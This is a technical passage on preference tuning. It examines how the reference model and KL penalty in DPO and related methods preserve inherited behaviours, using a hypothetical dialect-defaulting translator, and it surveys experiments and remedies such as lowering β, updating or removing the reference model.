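The log-odds of dialect B form a straight line when plotted against 1/β. The intercept is the reference model's log-odds, and the slope is the raters' log-odds. For the translator, the intercept is −2.9 and the slope is 0.85, which corresponds to the readers' 70% preference for dialect B.

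A rising line with a low intercept suggests that the KL penalty is the obstacle. A falling line means the labels or the reward model favour A. A flat line could mean that the dialects earn equal reward, that few comparisons contrasted them, or that training was too short to move the policy. Real policies rarely reach the optimum, so the direction of the line is more reliable than its exact slope.

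The closed-form optimum also suggests a cheaper version that needs no retraining. The developer mixes the reference model and one tuned policy when generating text:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\lambda}$$

If $\pi_\theta$ is the exact optimum at β, it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{r/\beta}$, and the mixture is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is the optimum at β/λ. The mixture is the reference model when λ is 0 and the tuned policy when λ is 1. A value above 1 gives the policy that a weaker penalty would produce. For example, a translator tuned at β = 0.5 would use B for 22% of translations. Setting λ to 2.5 would raise that to 78%, the same as tuning at β = 0.2.

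The developer would mix the models' probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates mixing complete responses. A high λ also exaggerates every change that training made, including mistakes. The mixture therefore indicates the direction in which training moved the policy more reliably than it predicts the result of retraining.

Changing β in DPO changes both the optimum and how far training pushes the preferred and rejected responses apart. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, estimate the average margin per token at which a ranking loss has almost stopped pushing the two responses apart. For DPO, it is about 5/(β × response length). With their average length of 182 tokens, the margin is about 0.3 on the natural-log scale at β = 0.1 and 2.7 at β = 0.01. A change that appears at a low β could therefore come from the weaker anchor to the reference model or from the harder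 push, and checking output quality helps to tell which.

### Swap the starting model, the anchor and the data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped instruction datasets between pretrained models, a method they call cross-tuning, to find the source of cognitive biases such as giving a different answer when a question contains an irrelevant number. They trained both OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of the datasets associated with their fine-tuned versions, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models.

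The researchers chose models whose biases had moved in opposite directions during their original fine-tuning. One test measured whether a believable conclusion affects judgements of valid arguments. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo's score had gone from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. If the instruction data caused the difference, swapping the datasets should have reversed the directions. For this bias and one other, most models kept the direction associated with their pretrained model.

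The researchers tested 32 biases. For each one, they compared the model's answers to a neutral prompt and to a prompt containing something that might trigger the bias. Thirty of the tests used 200 scenarios with five variations each. They then checked whether models with similar bias scores shared a pretrained model or an instruction dataset. The table gives silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when models resemble their own group more than the other.

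| Models grouped by | One score per bias | Separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Automatic clustering | 0.104 | 0.052 |

The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data, but every score was close to zero, so the groups overlapped heavily. When each bias was represented by one score, models with different pretrained origins were on average 12% further apart than models with the same origin. For instruction data, the difference was 4%.

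Some biases also varied with the random seed, from near zero with one seed to much stronger with another. The three-seed averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A developer who compares single runs could easily mistake variation between seeds for an inherited bias.

In the main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues trained only added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, which might have increased the pretrained model's influence. But they found the same pattern in public versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B whose developers had trained all the weights. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the effect isn't due only to their pretraining text.

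These runs used instruction tuning, with no preference pairs and no KL penalty. A pattern of biases in the starting weights can evidently survive fine-tuning without that penalty. Finding the same pattern after DPO would therefore not show that the penalty had preserved it.

For preference tuning, a full design would test every combination of two sets of starting weights, two anchors and two preference datasets. Three seeds for each of the eight combinations would require 24 runs. To estimate the anchor's effect, the developer averages the feature's log-odds over all runs with one anchor and subtracts the average for the other. The same calculation works for the starting weights and the data.

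DPO allows a reference model from a different model family because its loss uses only the probabilities of complete responses. But if the reference model differs from the starting model, the implicit reward no longer starts at zero, and the policy may appear to have learned a preference that its starting weights already had. Comparing the policy's outputs before and after training avoids this mistake.

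A smaller experiment changes only the anchor, as Yuan and colleagues' comparison of DPO and HyPO partly did.

### Train on random feedback

A control run with random feedback shows how much a behaviour changes when the labels carry no information. In DPO, the developer keeps the same response pairs and settings but picks each winner by coin flip. Either response is then equally likely to win, so the optimum given by the odds rule is the reference model's distribution at every β. If the behaviour still shifts consistently over several seeds, the training process is changing it. Subtracting this shift from the change seen with real labels gives a better estimate of the labels' effect. Both runs need the same number of steps, and training must stop before the policy memorises the random labels.

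Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran a similar control on mathematical reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, and randomly rewarded each answer with 1 or 0. Accuracy on a 500-problem benchmark started at 49.4% and rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong solution. Random rewards usually did not help Llama and OLMo models.

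Part of the gain came from the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers even though it couldn't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% of the time without. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in 95.6% of its answers. Before that training, making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. A researcher who tested a new reward on Qwen without also testing random rewards could have credited the new reward with improvements that random rewards would also have produced.

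Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much GRPO can change a token's probability before it collects new samples. A 20% limit lets a token's probability rise from 50% to 60%, but from 1% to only 1.2%. They argue that this asymmetry amplifies common behaviours. When they removed clipping, individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

Later work disputes the explanation and, in some cases, the result:

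- **Memorised benchmarks.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem from the same benchmark. It reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards produced no reliable improvement.
- **Low starting scores.** Wu and colleagues also found that a chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, so some of the apparent gain was recovery from a poor prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training ought at least to beat the free alternative of putting a few worked examples in the prompt.
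- **Clipping.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive limits on the clipping bias and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal, though it does make the output less varied. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorised answers in particular layers of the network. But it treats a question as leaked whenever the model gets it right only after training, so it would also count real improvements as memorisation.

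In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic problems to separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the source of the responses. They generated one set of responses from each of two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the developers switched to more selective, task-focused data. They then trained each checkpoint on each set with identical random rewards. The table summarises 16 runs for each combination.

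| Wrote the answers | Trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain, points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from both sets of answers, so its weights must account for that difference. Both checkpoints also gained more on average from the later checkpoint's answers, so the source of the answers mattered too.

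The best results are much less informative than the averages. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness, but picking the best of 16 runs by test accuracy introduces that information. The large spread in results may also explain why other researchers see gains in some runs and losses in others.

In theory, a model should learn nothing systematic from labels assigned by coin toss. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review an analysis in which learning speed is proportional to one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Both rates are 50% for a coin toss, so the learning speed is zero and the policy should drift without direction. In one experiment they cite, a model learned nothing when half the labels were wrong.

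These studies concern mathematics and GRPO, and DPO has no clipping step, so a developer tuning a translator would need to run the control with the translator's own tuning method and starting model. Even a clear change under random feedback wouldn't show whether the anchor mattered, because both runs start from the same weights.

### Compare people and models on pairs that differ in one feature

Raters weigh many considerations when they choose between ordinary responses. Having new raters judge pairs that differ in only one feature measures what people want more directly. Scoring the same pairs with the reward model, the reference model and the tuned policy then shows where their rankings differ.

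Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers paired the two rewrites so that both had any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair by majority vote, and the researchers compared the results with the choices of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges.

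Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for list formatting. Both the reward models and people strongly favoured lists, so a strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily an error. The chatbot judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

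When the researchers gave the reward models extra training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. The lack of such pairs in the original data therefore probably contributed to those errors. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the new training overcorrected.

In a test of the translator, if readers prefer B but the reward model scores A higher, the reward is wrong. If readers prefer B and the reward model also scores B higher, but the policy writes A, the cause is the policy's training or its reference model.

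Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length turns a clear sentence about exercise into a long, stilted one, so people may reject it for its style as much as its length. With only 100 pairs, each estimate of human preference has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The raters for four of the five features lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so another group might choose differently.

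### What preference labels cannot identify

Even unlimited votes can't show whether raters prefer a feature because it improves the response or because they share a bias. *BA-DPO* proves this for a model in which annotator $k$ has a personal bias $\theta_k$ toward responses with a given feature:

$$P_k(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)+\theta_k(\delta_1-\delta_2)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If we add a constant $c$ to the reward of every response with the feature and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias, all the probabilities stay the same. We can therefore use the votes to estimate differences between annotators' biases, provided that comparisons link the annotators, but not the bias they share.

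Suppose two readers judge pairs of translations that differ only in dialect, A or B. The first reader chooses B 77% of the time and the second 60%, which correspond to log-odds of about 1.2 and 0.4. Two explanations predict exactly the same votes. In one, B is no better than A, and both readers are biased toward it by those amounts. In the other, B is better by 0.8, the first reader is biased toward it by 0.4, and the second is biased against it by 0.4.

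The choice between them strongly affects the tuned model. Moving a constant $c$ from the biases to the reward multiplies the policy's odds of using the feature by $e^{c/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, moving 0.8 multiplies the odds by about 3,000. If the developer treats the translator's 70% preference for B as pure bias, the optimal policy uses B 5% of the time, as the reference model does. If the developer treats it as a real improvement, the policy uses B 99.6% of the time.

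By default, BA-DPO resolves the ambiguity by keeping the reference model's rate. In the test where simulated annotators favoured women's names, DPO raised the names' share from 50% to 96% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, while BA-DPO held it to 55%. BA-DPO also recovered individual annotators' biases, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 for the two attributes tested. But the researchers had chosen a balanced reference model. With the translator's reference model, the same default would preserve a 95% share for dialect A.

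*BA-DPO* suggests using judgements from annotators known to be unbiased, or choosing a target rate. Neither is straightforward for dialects. Readers may prefer their own dialect because it is easier to understand or because it feels like theirs, and a translator's developer may want to respect both reasons. To decide which reason counts as bias, the developer has to decide what the translator is for.

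### Faults caused by optimisation

Some faults come from neither the raters nor the reference model. A ranking loss depends on the difference between two responses' scores, so it barely changes when both scores shift equally. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found that preference training can build up a shift of this kind inside the network until the model can no longer write.

Just before choosing a token, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers compared these states before and after training and found that nearly all had shifted in the same direction, for both chosen and rejected responses. The model's output layer turns this shift into a higher score for particular tokens. Once this increase exceeds the lead that the model's original top token had over one of these tokens, the model starts to choose the boosted token instead.

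In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained to rank descriptions of driving decisions. It picked the best of four responses in 99.5% of new cases, but 96% of the texts it wrote were degenerate, mostly repeating "textt", a token to which the original model had assigned a very low probability. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way, though some needed up to six times as much training.

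Interventions show that the shift caused the collapse. Adding it to the original Llama model's hidden states produced the same repetition, while random shifts of equal size didn't. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's token scores reduced the share of degenerate texts from 100% to 0%.

The main loss scored responses by their average log-probability per token and had no reference model. On the UltraFeedback pairs, 99% of texts were degenerate with or without a reference model added to this loss, compared with only 3% for standard DPO at β = 0.1. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to how soon its loss stops updating the model. Updates nearly stop at a margin of 0.3 per token under DPO and 42 under the main loss.

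This extreme collapse is therefore unlikely in an ordinary DPO run. But standard DPO also produced a milder form of the shared shift, and even supervised fine-tuning produced one. In principle, such a shift could make a dialect's words more or less common without any comparison favouring them. A developer can check for this by averaging the change in hidden states between the reference and tuned models, then seeing which words the average change makes more probable.

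Optimisation can also distort the sorting test. Across 17 runs, policies that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to generate text that two reward models scored lower, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. A developer who looked only at rankings might conclude that tuning had fixed the inherited errors when it had damaged the model.

### Applying the tests to a dialect default

Suppose the translator's reference model uses B 5% of the time, and the policy uses it 8% of the time after tuning at β = 0.5. The table shows the pattern each cause would produce on its own.

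| Test | KL penalty | Starting weights or too little training | Labels favour A | Side effect of optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the feature | B wins most contrasts but remains rare | Same as for the KL penalty | B loses most contrasts | B's rate moves against the labels |
| Sort pairs | Implicit reward favours B, but large errors remain | Little movement, even on small errors | Implicit reward favours A | Rankings may improve while the output doesn't |
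| Decrease β | B becomes more common | B's rate barely changes | B becomes rarer | B's rate or the text quality changes unpredictably |
| Change only the anchor to one that favours B | B becomes more common | B's rate barely changes | B becomes more common, but less than the anchor implies | The side effect may remain |
| Use random labels | B stays near 5% | B stays near 5% | B becomes more common than with the real labels | A similar change appears |
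| Ask new readers | They prefer B | They prefer B | They prefer A, unless the labels were wrong | They prefer B |

The counts come first because they can make most of the other tests unnecessary. If the data contain few contrasts between the dialects, changing β won't help much. If there are many contrasts and B wins 70% of them, the odds rule predicts that B's share will reach 22%. If B's share is only 8%, the KL penalty alone can't explain the default. Training may have stopped too early, or the policy may not have fully learned the preferences in the comparisons.

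Sorting the pairs helps to tell these apart. If the implicit reward favours B on nearly every contrasting pair, the policy has learned the preference but hasn't moved far enough. More training at the same β should bring its use of B closer to 22%. Decreasing β to 0.2 raises the optimum to 78%, so if the policy still uses B 8% of the time after much longer training, something else must be keeping it from using B more often.

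Replacing the reference model gives the clearest evidence about the KL penalty. If the new reference model uses both dialects equally, and the starting weights and labels stay the same, the optimal share of dialect B at β = 0.5 rises from 22% to 84%. If the labels favoured dialect A by 70% to 30%, that share would be only 16% with the new reference model. Changing the starting weights while keeping the original reference model would show whether the remaining default to dialect A comes from those weights.

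Training on random labels then gives a baseline. If B's share also rises from 5% to 8% when coin tosses decide the winners, the real labels may have contributed nothing to the increase. This test needs several seeds, because a three-point difference could easily be chance.

Testing with new readers comes last because it costs the most, but only this test can show whether the original labels reflected what people want. If the readers choose A, the default may suit them, even if the KL penalty also contributed to it. If they choose B 70% of the time, the translator is failing most of them. Their votes don't determine whether B should appear in 70% of translations, in all of them, or only when a reader asks for it.

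## Weakening, moving, replacing or removing the reference model

If tests show that the reference model is limiting a policy, a developer can lower β, update the reference model during training, choose a different one, or switch to a loss without one. Each remedy can move the policy away from inherited behavior, but each also changes how well training guards against reward hacking and degenerate text.

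### Lowering β

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO at several values of β to tune SFT versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B (the latter called Tulu-2-7B). They trained on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table shows length-adjusted scores from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own answers. It also shows the policy's ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

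| β | Mistral score | Mistral ranking accuracy | Tulu score | Tulu ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

Both models did best at a β well below 0.1, the value earlier developers had used for the same starting models. But the useful range is narrow. Mistral's score rose from 14.03 at β = 0.1 to 16.25 at 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at 0.005. At 0.01, Tulu was already worse than its starting model. Mistral's score also dipped at 0.05, which suggests that differences of less than a point mean little.

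Ranking accuracy kept rising as β fell, even though the text got worse. The implicit reward's accuracy changed much less, from 72% to 77% for Mistral and from 77% to 75% for Tulu. The policies had therefore learned the preferences about equally well at every β, and lowering β mainly brought their own rankings closer to what they had learned.

To see why quality fell, Liu, Liu and Cohan compared each token's probability before and after tuning. At low β, the probabilities of a small set of tokens changed enormously. A fall of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most probability, so responses grew longer as β fell. The KL penalty applies to whole responses and doesn't prevent extreme changes in the probability of single tokens.

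Under the odds rule, a low β also exaggerates small majorities, so a developer who lowers β to remove a default may remove the answer the minority prefers too.

### Why one β can't suit every prompt

Suppose the hypothetical translator's reference model uses dialect B for 70% of informal texts but only 5% of formal ones, and that readers prefer B in 70% of comparisons for both. The reference model already matches readers' preferences on informal texts and needs correcting only on formal ones. The odds rule gives these shares for B:

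| β | Informal texts | Formal texts |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 70% | 5% |
| 1 | 84% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 22% |
| 0.22 | 99% | 70% |

The value of β that corrects the formal texts also nearly eliminates dialect A from the informal texts. The optimum multiplies the reference odds by the readers' odds even where the reference odds already reflect what readers want, so it counts their preference twice.

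Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this result for every loss, including DPO and IPO, that depends only on how the policy-to-reference probability ratios of the two responses compare and uses one penalty weight for all prompts. If the policy that minimises such a loss improves on the reference model where the reference is poor, it must do worse than the reference where the reference is ideal. Hu and colleagues also show that lowering β towards zero leads DPO to a policy that always gives the single most preferred answer, rather than to the ideal policy.

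The theorem's ideal policy gives answers in proportion to people's preferences, but a developer who wants the most popular answer every time would count the move from 70% to 99% as an improvement. The theorem also describes exact minimisers, and training that stops early may do less damage on prompts the model already handled correctly. Yuan and colleagues' correction, which drops the reference model only from pairs it ranks wrongly, is outside the family the theorem covers, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it could do better.

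### Updating the reference model during training

A developer can also let the reference model follow the policy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two ways of doing this. A hard update replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy after a fixed number of steps. A soft update blends the two models' weights after every step:

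$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Here α sets how quickly the reference model follows the model being trained. The DPO version is called TR-DPO, after trust-region methods, which limit how far each optimisation step can go.

A hard update resets every implicit reward to zero and every pair's gradient weight to one half. It also makes wrong rankings easier to reverse. Suppose training at β = 0.1 has raised the translator's use of B from 5% to 27% before the update. The update lowers the reference odds against B from 19 to 1 to 2.7 to 1, so the loss has to fall only to 0.645, rather than 0.557, for the ranking to be correct.

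Gorbatovski and colleagues aimed instead to reduce over-optimisation. During DPO, preferred responses often lose probability to responses outside the data. The team suspected that this becomes hard to reverse once the loss has flattened, and that updating the reference model would restore the curvature.

On AlpacaEval 2, an SFT version of Llama-3-8B scored 18.2% after DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. An already instruction-tuned version gained less, scoring 40.3% after DPO, 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones. The researchers took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper and replicated its set-up for their own runs, so differences between the two sets of runs could explain some of the gain.

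The direct comparisons, which used Pythia models of three sizes on two tasks, were less favourable. TR-DPO won more often than it lost against DPO in five of the six combinations of size and task with hard updates, but in only three with soft updates. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the TR-DPO versions produced better text than ordinary DPO at the same distance from the SFT model, and their best results came at greater distances.

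Frequent updates can leave little of the original reference model in the blend. The Llama runs used α = 0.8, so after ten soft updates the SFT model's own weights make up about one ten-millionth of it. The later reference models still descend from the SFT model, because the policy started from its weights.

### How far a moving reference can drift

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the effect of repeatedly updating the reference model. If training reaches the exact optimum before each update, the first round gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Using that policy as the next reference model gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, and after $i$ rounds the optimum is the same as if the original reference model had been kept fixed and β divided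 by $i$. The table applies this to the translator at β = 0.5, first with an accurate reward model and then with one that wrongly predicts a 30% preference for B.

| Rounds | Equivalent β | B's share, accurate reward | B's share, wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 22% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 61% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 89% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.001% |

The readers' 70% lies between the second and third rounds, and nothing in the method makes training stop there. Any error in the reward compounds at the same rate. A moving reference model therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually goes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps each change small by penalising distance from a recent copy of the policy, because its reward encourages shorter reasoning, which can make a model stop too early and forget how to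 reason.

In practice, updating the reference model can achieve more than lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarise Reddit posts with GRPO, using a separate, larger reward model to supply the preference labels and judge the results. Periodically resetting the reference model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 62% to 78% for Pythia 1B, from 69% to 76% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54% to 70% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but made no real difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets.

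They attribute the gain to training beyond the point where the reward levels off. The gradients then shrink, and the policy settles where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. The learned reward model was also more accurate there. But resetting the reference model in DPO changed the win rate by less than two points for every model, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues reported. On a more general instruction dataset, resets under GRPO did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty for two models and worse for a third.

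The longest runs with resets come from NVIDIA. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight successive runs, totalling about 16,000 GPU-hours, that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on tasks with automatically checked answers. The penalty was tiny (β = 0.0001), but the researchers report that it could still dominate the loss. They reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Extending the first run without a reset caused a sharp drop in coding scores, while a reset allowed further gains. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports the same reasoning for ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), where training against a fixed reference model stalled after a few hundred steps.

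Each NVIDIA reset also cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients, and later runs changed the data, the reward and the permitted response length. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of the reference model. None of these studies measured whether an inherited habit, such as a default dialect, weakened.

### Choosing a stronger reference model

DPO also works with a reference model other than the one the model being trained starts from. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried two stronger reference models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (which scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (which scored 34.40). The table gives the best score at any β.

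| Reference model | Score when tuning Mistral-7B | Score when tuning Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model being tuned | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model did best with a reference model from its own family. With Mistral-v0.2 as the reference, Tulu never improved on its starting score of 8.50 and produced degenerate text at β = 0.1 and below. The researchers suggest that the reference model must be similar to the one being tuned, perhaps in its architecture or pretraining text. The two don't need the same tokenizer, since Tulu improved with Llama 3 as its reference even though they split text into tokens differently. However, that gain was only 0.7 points, and the experiment covered only four combinations.

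Some of Mistral's gain probably came from imitating the reference model. At β = 10, where preferences can barely move the optimum, it already scored 18.74, and its best score, at β = 1, was just below the reference model's. A developer who borrows a stronger reference model will therefore probably pick up its habits too. For the translator, a reference model that used both dialects equally would bring B to 70% at β = 1, but one that wrote A even more consistently would make the default worse.

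### Repairing the reference model first

If no suitable model exists, more SFT can repair the reference model before preference tuning begins. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024) tested this order on translation. Professional translators often correct a machine's draft. Each correction provides a preference pair without anyone having to judge the two versions separately, because the editor meant the new version to be better. The researchers had 7,000 such edits for English to German and 9,290 for English to Russian.

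They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, in five ways. IPO used the pairs alone, and a variant they call dCPO added a term for imitating the edited translation. Two further runs applied these methods after SFT on the edited translations. The scores below are from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic quality metric, computed here from only the source and the translation.

| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
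|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| dCPO | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| SFT, then dCPO | 97.6 | 94.8 |

In the Russian experiment, the untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. IPO alone recovered only a small part of the lost quality, whereas SFT recovered nearly all of it and left little for preference tuning to improve. Berger and colleagues explain that preference tuning changes the relative probability of two responses, so both can remain improbable. SFT directly raises the probability of the better response. But SFT changed both the starting weights and the reference model, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

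SFT could repair the translator without raising the reference model's use of B to the readers' 70%. Raising it from 5% to 30% would be enough, because the optimum at β = 0.5 would then be exactly 70%. The developer wouldn't have to lower β, but would need good examples in dialect B and would have to know about the fault beforehand.

Post-edits may not supply those examples. Editors left 57% of the Russian drafts unchanged, and an editor given an accurate draft in dialect A will probably fix any errors but keep the dialect. SFT can also introduce new faults, as it did in Llama 13B with hostile text about gender-diverse people.

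### Losses without a reference model

The best-known reference-free methods replace the reference model with some other restraint. SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token and asks the preferred response to lead by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens, and dividing by it corrects for length.

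CPO (contrastive preference optimisation), designed for translation, drops the reference model from the DPO loss and adds a term for imitating the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes CPO's loss as derived from an upper bound on DPO's. Berger and colleagues call the change an ad hoc way to avoid running a second model. Their own variant keeps the reference model because computing its probabilities in advance takes very little compute.

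ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also imitates the preferred response, but compares the two responses by their odds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

In this formula, $p_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and λ weights the comparison. ORPO can combine SFT and preference tuning in one stage because it includes imitation.

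Imitation keeps the policy close to the preferred responses, so if the SFT model wrote them, the policy picks up that model's habits again. Liu, Fang and colleagues describe an earlier method, SLiC-HF, in which the response to imitate can be the SFT model's top-ranked candidate.

To isolate the reference model's contribution, Liu, Liu and Cohan removed it from DPO without replacing it. They prove that the resulting loss has the same optimum as maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy. Trained with this loss, Mistral-7B scored at most 12.84 (at β = 100), compared with 16.25 with DPO. It ranked 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 61% for DPO, but its responses averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO and 205 for the starting model.

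In the same study, whether DPO or ORPO scored higher depended on tuning. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable set-up, above a published DPO model trained at β = 0.1 but below DPO at its best β. A similar search over ORPO's settings might also have improved its score.

### What removal assumes

Removing the reference model doesn't make a loss neutral. For two responses of the same length, the reference-free DPO loss equals the loss with a reference model that chooses every token uniformly at random, because that model gives both responses the same probability and the reference log-ratio is zero. The two losses differ when the lengths differ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the uniform model would give a response with one extra token 1/50,000 of the probability of the shorter one.

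Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, show the bias that results from removing the reference model. They train a small agent to prefer the actions a larger model takes with extra information over the actions it takes without that information. Suppose that at some step the larger model chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with or without the information. Each action is then preferred to the other in 9% of pairs, and in the remaining pairs the two actions are the same. Without a reference model, the optimum is an even split, although nothing in the data favours changing the larger model's 90–10 split. With a reference model in the loss, the optimum would be the reference model's own split.

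For dialects, that bias may be what the developer wants. The table compares the remedies for the translator at the exact optimum and includes the sentence with five independent dialect choices. β is 0.5 except in the second row.

| Remedy | B's share, one choice | B's share, five choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.0002% |
| Lower β to 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Update the reference model once | 61% | 0.001% |
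| Raise B to 30% of each choice by SFT | 70% | 7% |
| Remove the reference model | 84% | 84% |

Of these, only removal treats the two sentences alike. At β = 1, it would give B a probability of 70% in both, matching the readers' preference. But the same bias applies to every other choice the model makes. If readers have no preference between a common word and a rare but acceptable one, the reference-free optimum uses each half the time. Conditional preference matching, proposed earlier, limits this effect by keeping the KL penalty for improbable text.

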